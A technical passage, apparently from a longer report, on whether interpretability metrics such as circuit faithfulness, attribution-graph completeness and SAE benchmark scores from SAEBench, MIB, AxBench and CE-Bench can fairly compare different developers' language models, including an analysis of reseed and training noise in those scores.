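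Reporting a circuit's size as a share of the model corrects for model size only if circuits grow in proportion to the model. Three heads are 2.1 per cent of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but 0.5 per cent of the heads in a model with 576. If both models solved a task with three heads, the larger model's circuit would seem four times as sparse. A limit of 5 per cent allows 7 heads in GPT-2 small and about 29 in the larger model, which makes high faithfulness easier to reach in the larger one.

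Faithfulness at one circuit size is one point on a curve, like an SAE's fidelity at one L0. *MIB*, a shared benchmark, combines faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. The shape of the curve depends on which part of the output the metric covers. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best subgraph of each size in several language models. A small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the model's predictions for the most likely tokens. A metric that covers only those tokens will therefore make the model's computation look more compact than a metric that covers the whole distribution.

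### Size at a fixed task loss

Developers could instead hold performance fixed and report how small a circuit can be while reaching it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small models trained on Python code. They forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two completions, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string.

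For each task, Gao and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, at which the correct completion typically gets a probability of about 86 per cent. They froze everything outside the circuit at its mean over the pretraining data. They then counted the circuit's edges, which they define as the nonzero weights between the remaining neurons and channels, and took the geometric mean over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar pretraining loss, and the ratio was roughly the same at other target losses.

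Part of this gap may come from how Gao and colleagues count edges. Their method removes nodes and then counts all the nonzero weights between those that remain. If ten nodes in a dense model feed into ten others, that makes 100 edges, even if most have almost no effect. The same number of nodes in a weight-sparse model might have only ten edges between them. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal, and doing so might narrow the gap.

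Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they also have better evidence. In one circuit, the model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list incorrectly. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests the meaning of single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones are interpretable, far more than in a dense model.

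Applying the measure to two developers' models would be harder. Gao and colleagues could match pretraining loss because they trained both models on the same data. A fixed target also favours the stronger model. Suppose developer A's full model has a task loss of 0.01 and developer B's has 0.14. A's circuit can perform much worse than the full model and still reach the target of 0.15, while B's has to preserve nearly all of its model's performance. Setting the target relative to each model's own loss would avoid this, but A's circuit would then have to perform much better than B's. A developer also couldn't easily improve its product's score by making the weights sparse, because weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

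### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic measure how much of a computation their explanation leaves out. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model. This is a much harder test than splicing in a reconstruction at a single layer, which is how most loss-recovered figures are measured.

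The best replacement model for 18L, a research model with 18 layers, chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Including easier prompts would probably have raised the figure, so another developer's result would be comparable only if it used the same filter.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the CLT's prediction differs from the real MLP output, and hold attention patterns fixed. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. They draw its computation as an attribution graph, with nodes for input tokens, active latents, error terms and possible outputs. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no incoming edges, because the CLT doesn't account for how the errors arise.

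Two scores measure how much the graph relies on these errors. Both start by scaling the absolute strengths of each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. This is different from the circuit completeness defined earlier.

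Take an invented graph with a single chain. The output gets 80 per cent of its input from latent P and the rest from an error node. P gets 70 per cent from latent Q, and Q gets 90 per cent from an input token, with errors again making up the rest. The replacement score is $0.8\times0.7\times0.9=0.50$. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, P has 0.8 and Q has 0.56, so the score is

$$\frac{1\times0.8+0.8\times0.7+0.56\times0.9}{1+0.8+0.56}=0.79.$$

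For one example prompt, a CLT with 10 million latents gave a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer gave 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is more sensitive to errors because they compound along a path. If every node gets 10 per cent of its input from errors, a three-step path has a replacement score of 0.73 and a six-step path 0.53, while completeness is 0.90 for both. A model that takes more steps to reach an answer will therefore tend to have a lower replacement score, even if the CLT explains each step equally well.

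CLTs shorten these paths, partly by merging repeated steps. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original model may take some of the steps that the CLT merges. If so, the CLT would score better but give a less accurate account of the mechanism.

The scores also fall when researchers prune a graph to make it readable, because pruned nodes count as errors. For another prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. Readers therefore need the number of nodes to interpret a completeness score, just as they need L0 to interpret a reconstruction score.

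Ameisen and colleagues also trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest had 30 million latents, a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent and an L0 of 235. The largest CLT for 18L had a third as many latents, an error of 11.5 per cent and an L0 of 88. On reconstruction alone, 18L is the better explained model, but Haiku is more capable and its latents often represented richer abstractions, so its CLT had more to explain. The figures don't show how large a CLT Haiku would need to match 18L, or whether any size would be enough.

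Even a graph with excellent scores can omit the important step, because the method doesn't explain attention patterns. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a latent for text following that option, but did not show how the model identified B as correct. The graph can also describe a mechanism that differs from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged over later layers.

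### Tasks that only one model can do

All these comparisons assume that both models can do the task. If B can't, its full-model score is close to its ablated score, so the denominator of faithfulness is near zero. For example, a full-model logit difference of 0.2, an ablated score of 0 and a circuit score of 0.5 give a faithfulness of 250 per cent. The problem is easier to see with a fixed target loss, because there is no circuit to report for a model that can't reach the target.

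Developers could restrict the comparison to tasks that both models do well. He et al. could compare circuits for recalling capital cities in three models from one family because each was at least 99.9 per cent accurate. But this restriction leaves out whatever only the stronger model can do, which may be what a regulator most wants explained. The stronger model's developer could explain every shared task perfectly without explaining any of the model's additional abilities.

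Another option is to measure how often a circuit agrees with the full model instead of how often it answers correctly. Méloux and colleagues' circuit error is the share of prompts on which the two give different outputs, so it can be computed even when the model is wrong. B could then be scored, but its circuit would explain a mistake, while A's would explain a correct answer.

### Whether circuits persist across scale

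Comparisons would be easier if models of different sizes solved a task in the same way. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) offers some evidence that they do. It tracks several circuits through training and across model sizes, and finds that the algorithm for identifying indirect objects remains consistent even when individual components change. Circuits in larger models have more components, and those components are more stable during training, with some exceptions.

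Later work complicates the relationship with size. In He and colleagues' test on capital cities, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models in the same family each needed three. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because He and colleagues counted only the fewest heads that could carry the answer, but together the results rule out a simple correction for model size. Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, though they measured stability over resampled prompts instead of over training, and the models differ in more than size.

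The evidence is stronger for shared algorithms than for shared components or circuit sizes, though most of it comes from small models and simple tasks. Two developers could therefore compare predictions made from their circuits rather than the number of attention heads in them. Each would use its circuit to predict an unexpected failure, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists, and test the prediction on both models. A correct prediction on the other developer's model would be evidence that the two models share an algorithm, even if their circuits differ in size.

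## Shared benchmark suites and what they hold fixed

Ablation method, L0, test text and prompt wording can all change a score even when the explanation stays the same. A shared benchmark suite removes many of these choices by supplying the data, the code and usually the subject models. Four suites published in 2025 cover SAEs, circuits and steering (changing a model's output in a chosen direction).

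### The eight metrics of SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most work on new SAE designs reported little beyond reconstruction at a given sparsity. The suite's eight metrics fall into four groups: reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and feature disentanglement.

The reconstruction metric is loss recovered against zero ablation, on 3,200 passages of web text. The interpretability metric is an autointerp score for 1,000 live latents per SAE. GPT-4o mini writes a description of each latent and uses it to predict which of 14 test passages activate that latent. Four of the passages activate it, and the other ten are chosen at random. If none of the random passages activated the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 71 per cent of the time, so a score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that.

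Sparse probing is one of two concept detection metrics. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a nurse's biography or a French text. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues pick the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a classifier on that latent alone. They repeat this with the top two and top five latents.

The other metric measures feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of what a general one should represent. Suppose an SAE has one latent for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the S latent off. The S latent then fails to activate on "short", which nobody would guess from its label. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to predict each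 token's first letter from the activation, find the latents that best match the classifier, and calculate what share of the letter information comes from other latents. They report one minus this share, so a higher score means less absorption.

The remaining four metrics test whether separate concepts have separate latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Karvonen and colleagues switch off the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.81, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 0.95, the score is $(0.81-0.60)/(0.95-0.60)=0.60$.
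- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes. Switching off the latents for one class should harm only that class's classifier. If its accuracy falls by 20 points and the others fall by 3 on average, the score is 0.17.
- RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies selected latent values from one entity to another. After a transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at leaving the others alone.
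- Unlearning forces latents that are active on hazardous biology text, but rarely on Wikipedia text, to negative values. The score depends on how far accuracy on biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99 per cent.

Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight metrics into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary and the metrics differ in scale and noise.

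### Better concepts, slightly worse reconstruction

The suite includes over 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

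The main result concerns Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages the smaller ones to keep latents for broad concepts. With 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. They led by 30 to 40 per cent on SCR and absorption. But they recovered slightly less loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so anyone who looked only at the sparsity–fidelity frontier would have rejected them. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than the others.

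Increasing SAE width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and autointerp scores for every design, but worsened absorption and SCR for most designs other than Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting caused the decline. Another possible explanation is undertraining, since all widths had the same number of training tokens and wide SAEs need more. The Gemma Scope results count against undertraining, because its developers trained wider SAEs for longer and absorption, SCR and TPP still got worse.

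How well a baseline is trained can reverse a ranking. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their training recipe for ReLU SAEs, and the retrained SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They think the earlier SAEs looked good because many latents were dead. A developer who trains a competitor's design carelessly could similarly make it look better or worse than it is.

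Other methods also outperform SAEs on several tasks in the suite. Karvonen and colleagues say that simpler methods do so on some tasks, which they keep for coverage. On RAVEL, a method that learns its own directions from labelled examples scored 0.87, which they treat as a rough upper limit for SAEs. However, SAE latents had higher autointerp scores than neurons or principal components, and single latents detected concepts better than single residual-stream coordinates.

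### MIB and the area under a faithfulness curve

*MIB* has one track for finding circuits and another for finding particular variables inside an activation. Both use indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from ARC. The second track adds RAVEL. The models tested are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

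The circuit track fixes the ablation. Every prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt, often one with a different answer, and components outside the circuit take the values they have on that prompt. Researchers then submit circuits that keep various shares of the model's edges, from 0.1 to 50 per cent, or submit importance scores from which the organisers build the circuits. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$, the two scores are

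$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

Two metrics measure faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that match the full model more closely, and zero is best. Using both helps with interpreting circuits that score above 100 per cent on faithfulness, because they raise CPR but also raise CMD.

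Averaging over circuit sizes removes the need to choose a single circuit, but it gives large circuits most of the weight. *MIB* estimates the area by drawing straight lines between the sizes it tests, so circuits with up to 5 per cent of edges cover only a twentieth of the range. A method whose circuits are useless up to 5 per cent and perfect from 10 per cent would have a CMD of 0.075. A second method whose circuits are 90 per cent faithful at every size up to 50 per cent would get the same score, although only the second has found a small circuit that works. The same arithmetic explains why the random circuits in *MIB* scored between 0.68 and 0.75, since circuits that recover nothing until the whole model is included have a CMD of 0.75.

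The best method on average was a form of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients instead of ablating edges one at a time. This version averages gradients at several points between the original and counterfactual prompts. Circuits made of whole nodes did poorly, because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, exact ablation of each edge did not always score best. *MIB* suggests that this is partly because the method is slow, so it ran on fewer examples, and partly because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

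In the second track, researchers write down a simple algorithm for the task and try to find its variables in the model. For addition, one variable is the carried digit. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If researchers have found the part of the activation that represents the carried digit, copying it from the second sum to the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

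Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from these predicted answers, did best overall. SAE latents were generally no better than plain neurons. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy for the position of the correct option in the colour questions averaged 77 per cent across layers for the learned directions, 63 per cent for neurons and 51 per cent for SAE latents. The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, since they are trained without access to the algorithm, but so are neurons.

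*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on *MIB*. Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team combined the scores of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the best gradient method. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the prompts were resampled, and got some of the lowest CMD scores.

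### AxBench and CE-Bench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model towards that concept. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope's SAE latents, so the benchmark should favour SAEs.

For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it. These are averages over both models:

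| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model to include the concept worked better on average than every other method. The two SAE rows use the same SAEs, so the large difference in detection comes entirely from the choice of latent. A classifier that only counts words does almost as well, which suggests many detection examples are easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

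Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench's results understate how well SAEs can steer models. They labelled Gemma Scope latents by matching their activity to user tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and chose a steering strength for each latent. Their scores were close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but lower than those for prompting. They also discarded latents that had little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches, so their results show what well-chosen latents can do, whereas Wu and colleagues tested a broad sample of concepts. Both results can be right, even though they come from the same benchmark and model family.

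*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without a language-model judge, whose answers can vary between runs. It uses 5,000 generated pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. An SAE scores well if some latent responds very differently to the two stories in a pair, and if some latent responds to the subject in an unusual way. Gulko and colleagues also subtract a penalty for active latents, and set its size to maximise agreement with SAEBench's autointerp scores. The penalty raised the rank correlation with those scores from 0.55 to 0.71 over 48 SAEs. Since they chose the penalty and measured the agreement on the same SAEs, 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic. CE-Bench is a cheaper substitute for SAEBench's judge, but because its penalty was fitted to the judge's scores, it doesn't provide independent evidence that those scores are right.

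New work continued in 2026 with the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) and SynthSAEBench, which scores SAEs on artificial data.

### One model at a time

These suites were designed to compare methods. They hold the subject model fixed and change the tool:

| Suite | Subject models | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M; also Gemma-2-9B | Layer, SAE training data, test data | SAE design, width, L0 |
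| *MIB*, circuits | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts, counterfactuals, circuit sizes | Search method |
| *MIB*, variables | The same four | Prompts, proposed algorithm | Way of dividing up the activation |
| AxBench | Gemma-2-2B and 9B (chat versions) | Concepts, instructions, judge | Detection or steering method |
| CE-Bench | Mainly Gemma-2-2B | Stories, scoring formula | SAE design, width, layer |

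A suite can therefore show that one method beats another on Gemma-2-2B, but not that Gemma-2-2B is easier to interpret or more completely explained than Llama-3.1-8B, even when both models appear in the same table. Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their metrics are meant for comparing different SAEs on the same model.

Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, and the SAEs on the random copy got higher TPP scores. They attribute this to the weaker classifiers on the random model. Classifications that are only just right may be easier to upset, but weaker classifiers also have less accuracy to lose, so the explanation is incomplete. The KL-based score was misleading in another way. The trained model's SAEs scored higher even though they changed its predictions more in absolute terms, because the score is relative to the damage done by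 deleting the activation, which is far greater in a trained model.

*MIB* gives an even clearer example, because several methods ran on the same task in two models. The CMD scores for indirect-object sentences include these (lower is better):

| Search method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Gradients, averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |
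| Discarding unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first and third rows come from *MIB*, and the other two from the competition that Arad and colleagues describe. GPT-2 is far better explained than Qwen under two of the methods, while Qwen is marginally ahead under the other two. A developer's score in such a table would reflect how well the search method suits the model as much as it reflects the model itself.

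CPR is even worse for comparing models. On the same task, the gradient method gave a CPR of 1.63 for Qwen, 1.85 for GPT-2, 2.08 for Llama and 3.20 for Gemma. Average faithfulness was above 100 per cent for all four, so Gemma's higher score doesn't mean that it is better explained.

Comparing models by their best score from any method avoids relying on one search, but it tends to favor models with more attempts. GPT-2 has more attempts than Llama because some methods take too much compute to run on the larger models, and the teams in the competition didn't submit every method for every model.

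### Adding a new model to a suite

A developer that wants to score its own model on SAEBench and *MIB* could run most of the code after changing the model's name and training some SAEs, but the scores would come from a different test.

Some models can't do some of the benchmark tasks, which limits what the suites can test. GPT-2 small got 6 per cent of *MIB*'s colour questions right. Picking one of the four letters at random would give 25 per cent, so the model presumably seldom answered with a letter. *MIB* concentrates on pairs of models and tasks with at least 75 per cent accuracy, and its circuit results cover 11 of the 20 possible pairs, counting easy and hard science questions as separate tasks. Only the indirect-object task has results for all four models. SAEBench has a similar problem with unlearning, since Gemma-2-2B did well enough to be tested on only one of the available question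 sets.

Even when a model can do a task, the suite may select examples based on the model's performance. SAEBench keeps the RAVEL entities and sentence templates on which the subject model is most accurate, and its unlearning metric uses only questions that the model gets right regardless of the order of the options. This is sensible for comparing SAEs on one model. But if developer A's model passes 800 of 1,000 questions and developer B's passes 200, their unlearning scores come from different sets of questions, and B's are probably easier. Using only the questions that both models pass would make the comparison fairer but would discard at least three-quarters of A's questions.

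Some of the tasks are too easy. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B already answer all the colour questions correctly, and current commercial models are far more capable. Perfect accuracy doesn't make a model's circuit trivial, but circuit scores can also reach their limit. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, three of the methods in *MIB* have a CMD of 0.01 or less, so CMD barely distinguishes them.

Ratios become unstable when a model leaves little to correct. In the earlier SCR example, the biased classifier is 60 per cent accurate and the best possible classifier is 95 per cent accurate, so a one-point change in accuracy after ablation moves the score by 0.03. If a stronger model separated gender and profession so well that the biased classifier was 85 per cent accurate, the same change would move the score by 0.10.

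The absorption metric takes its test items from the subject model's vocabulary, keeping only tokens made up entirely of English letters, so models with different tokenisers get different test sets. Suppose one model stores "strawberry" as a single token and another splits it into "straw" and "berry". The first has to represent an S, while the second has to represent an S and a B, although no word in the text starts with B. In a model that reads one character at a time, each token would be its own first letter, so the test set would shrink to the alphabet and contain no multi-letter tokens to absorb the letter latents.

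Other tasks have the same weakness. *MIB* uses only names that are a single token in all its models, so adding a model might mean changing the names. In SAEBench's version of RAVEL, the swap affects only the last token of an entity, which may be the whole name in one model and a fragment of it in another. The problem is worst in arithmetic. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, so *MIB* leaves them out of the arithmetic circuits. It does look for the carried digit in Gemma, but the results are at chance, whereas learned directions reach 65 per cent at Llama's best layer. *MIB* attributes this to the tokenisers, since Llama stores multi-digit numbers as single tokens. A reader who saw only the scores could easily conclude that Llama's arithmetic is more interpretable.

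Companies mostly sell models trained further to follow instructions, whereas SAEBench uses base models, which have only learned to predict text. AxBench uses chat models, but no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B existed at the time, so Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version. Gemma Scope does include some SAEs trained on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The average steering score for SAEs was 0.16 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.17 on the 9-billion-parameter one. Model size may make no difference, or a better-matched SAE may have made up for the larger model being harder to steer.

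Prompting scores rose by half, from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. This is probably because the larger model follows instructions better, which helps users but has little to do with interpretability. Any steering benchmark that counts fluency and instruction-following will favor more capable models.

*MIB* keeps some of its test prompts private and scores the circuits that researchers upload, which requires access to the models. A commercial developer that won't release its weights would have to run the test itself, so the organisers would need to either give it the private prompts or trust its score on the public ones.

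### The value of a common test and the risk of tuning to it

Shared suites have already corrected several mistaken impressions. Before *MIB*, each group could choose its own ablation method, and Miller and colleagues documented the inconsistent results. The suites also showed that neurons perform well on *MIB* and prompting performs well on AxBench, results that the inventors of a new SAE would have had little reason to look for. Jørgensen and Hansen could dispute the AxBench result in detail because the instructions, the rating scale and the baseline scores were public.

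Researchers may improve their benchmark scores without improving their explanations. SAEBench's absorption metric covers only first letters, and its SCR metric uses eight pairs of classes drawn from two datasets. A designer could tune an SAE until it has clean latents for letters and professions without learning whether it also separates, for example, sarcasm from criticism. Scoring an SAE takes only an hour or two on a consumer graphics card, which makes the suite useful to small groups but also makes it easy to try fifty variants and publish the best.

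*MIB* guards against overfitting in two ways. Its private indirect-object test uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so memorising the public examples won't help. It also includes two tasks that researchers had hardly studied, because repeated work on the same tasks can lead to progress that doesn't carry over to others. The private test guards against overfitting to particular names, but not against a method that works only on indirect-object sentences. In a comparison between developers, a developer could also train the subject model itself to do well on the suite's tasks.

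Replacing the tasks regularly would make tuning harder, and *MIB* is meant to change as the field does. But scores from before and after a replacement can't be compared directly. Even a small revision to a metric can cause this problem, as happened with SAEBench's absorption metric. The December 2024 version counted absorption only when another latent supplied at least 40 per cent of the letter information, while the later version has no such minimum and also counts partial absorption. The same SAE could get a different score from each version, so a developer who wanted to show progress between releases would have to rescore its old SAEs.

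## How much of a score difference is noise

Scoring the same SAE twice rarely gives the same number. The benchmark code picks passages and latents at random, the classifiers it trains start from random weights, and a language-model judge may change its answers. Developer A's lead of 0.05 over developer B is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation from these sources.

### One SAE, scored five times

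*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's metrics: sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, autointerp and sae-probes. The last, added after SAEBench was published, is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin, who is one of SAEBench's authors, left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

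He took an SAE from Gemma Scope with 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran each metric on it five times, changing only the random seed. Because the SAE stayed the same, any spread in the scores is reseed noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal distribution:

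$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For single scores on four SAEs, the table gives the difference that two equally good SAEs would reach or exceed only one time in 20. The left-hand column of figures is Chanin's, and the other figures come from applying the same formula to his standard deviations.

| Metric | Gemma-2-2B, 65k latents | Gemma-2-2B, 16k | GPT-2 small, 32k | Llama-3.1-8B, 32k |
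|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | 0.086 | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.028 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

A lead of 0.05 would exceed the noise everywhere in the top four rows, but on the Gemma SAEs it would be within the noise in the bottom two rows. On GPT-2, the noise threshold for SCR with 500 latents switched off is larger than the average score of 0.222.

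A developer can't use a noise estimate from someone else's model, because the standard deviation can differ widely between models. For SCR with 500 latents, Chanin's tables show a standard deviation of 0.007 on Llama and 0.060 on GPT-2, although he suggests that it varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs. RAVEL has no noise estimate outside Gemma, because SAEBench's code includes RAVEL data only for Gemma-2-2B.

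The thresholds are uncertain because, with five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The one-in-20 error rate also applies to each comparison separately, so a developer who compared two equally good SAEs on ten independent metrics would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "reliable" difference.

### Deciding whether one gap is real

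For example, on TPP with 50 latents switched off, the wider of the two Gemma SAEs averaged 0.094 and the narrower one 0.138. If these were single scores, the gap of 0.044 would be well below the threshold of 0.083, too small to show which SAE was better at the task.

But each figure is an average of five runs, and averaging reduces the noise. With $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S},$$

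where $t_{2S-2}$ is the 95 per cent value of the t-distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. For five runs this is $2.31 \times 0.63\,s$, or about $1.46\,s$. The pooled standard deviation of the two SAEs is 0.023, so the threshold is 0.034 and the gap is larger than that. (Chanin's text gives multipliers of about 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, but his formula gives 2.3 and 1.5.)

So the narrower SAE does score higher on this test. It may still not be the better SAE, because reseeding changes a test's random choices but not its datasets. Sparse probing and sae-probes both measure how well a single latent detects a concept, yet their results differ. On the five datasets of sparse probing, the narrower SAE scores 0.756 and the wider one 0.722, a gap more than three times the threshold for averages of five runs. On the 113 datasets of sae-probes, both score 0.763. The lead comes from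 the particular datasets or from how each test trains its classifiers, which rerunning sparse probing alone would not reveal.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Training the SAE adds a separate source of noise. To measure it, Chanin trained new SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training.

The first comparison was designed to be easy, with four SAEs that differed in design (BatchTopK or Matryoshka) and in L0 (50 or 100), each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. For each metric, dividing the spread between the four SAEs by the typical variation from one checkpoint to the next gave a ratio. It was 14.2 for MSE, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent, and 1.8 for autointerp. It was about 1 for RAVEL's measure of success at changing the chosen attribute, so picking the best SAE from one checkpoint on that measure would be roughly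 a matter of chance.

The other comparison is closer to what researchers usually do when they adjust a method. It uses four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differ only in how many inner dictionaries each training step samples, from one to four. Chanin trained each version from three random seeds and split the variance of each score into parts due to the version, the training seed and the checkpoint. The version accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variance in only 7 of the 34 scores he examined. Pure noise would produce a share above 20 per cent less than once in 1,000 trials. Four of the seven are basic statistics: MSE, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of live latents. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and one of RAVEL's three scores.

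For sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5 per cent of the variance and the training seed for 71 per cent. If a developer trained each version once and published the winner, the result would mostly reflect the seed. On nine of the 34 scores, a different version won with every seed, but Chanin points out that this would happen 38 per cent of the time if winners were drawn at random.

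A metric might also fail to separate these four SAEs because they are equally good, which the test can't rule out. But even the metrics steady enough to separate similar SAEs rank them differently. With all three seeds, the reconstruction scores were better for the version with one inner dictionary, while the sae-probes scores with five latents were better for the version with two.

More seriously, SCR and TPP scores could fall as training went on. SCR with ten latents switched off, the usual setting, dropped by 0.065 per billion tokens for the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 50, which is twice the threshold for a reliable difference. TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four SAEs. Chanin considers this a red flag, since developers could score higher by stopping training early. This reasoning assumes that longer training improves latents, but an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by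 mixing features, so the latents may really have become worse. Checking that requires SAEs whose quality is already known.

### Scores against known features

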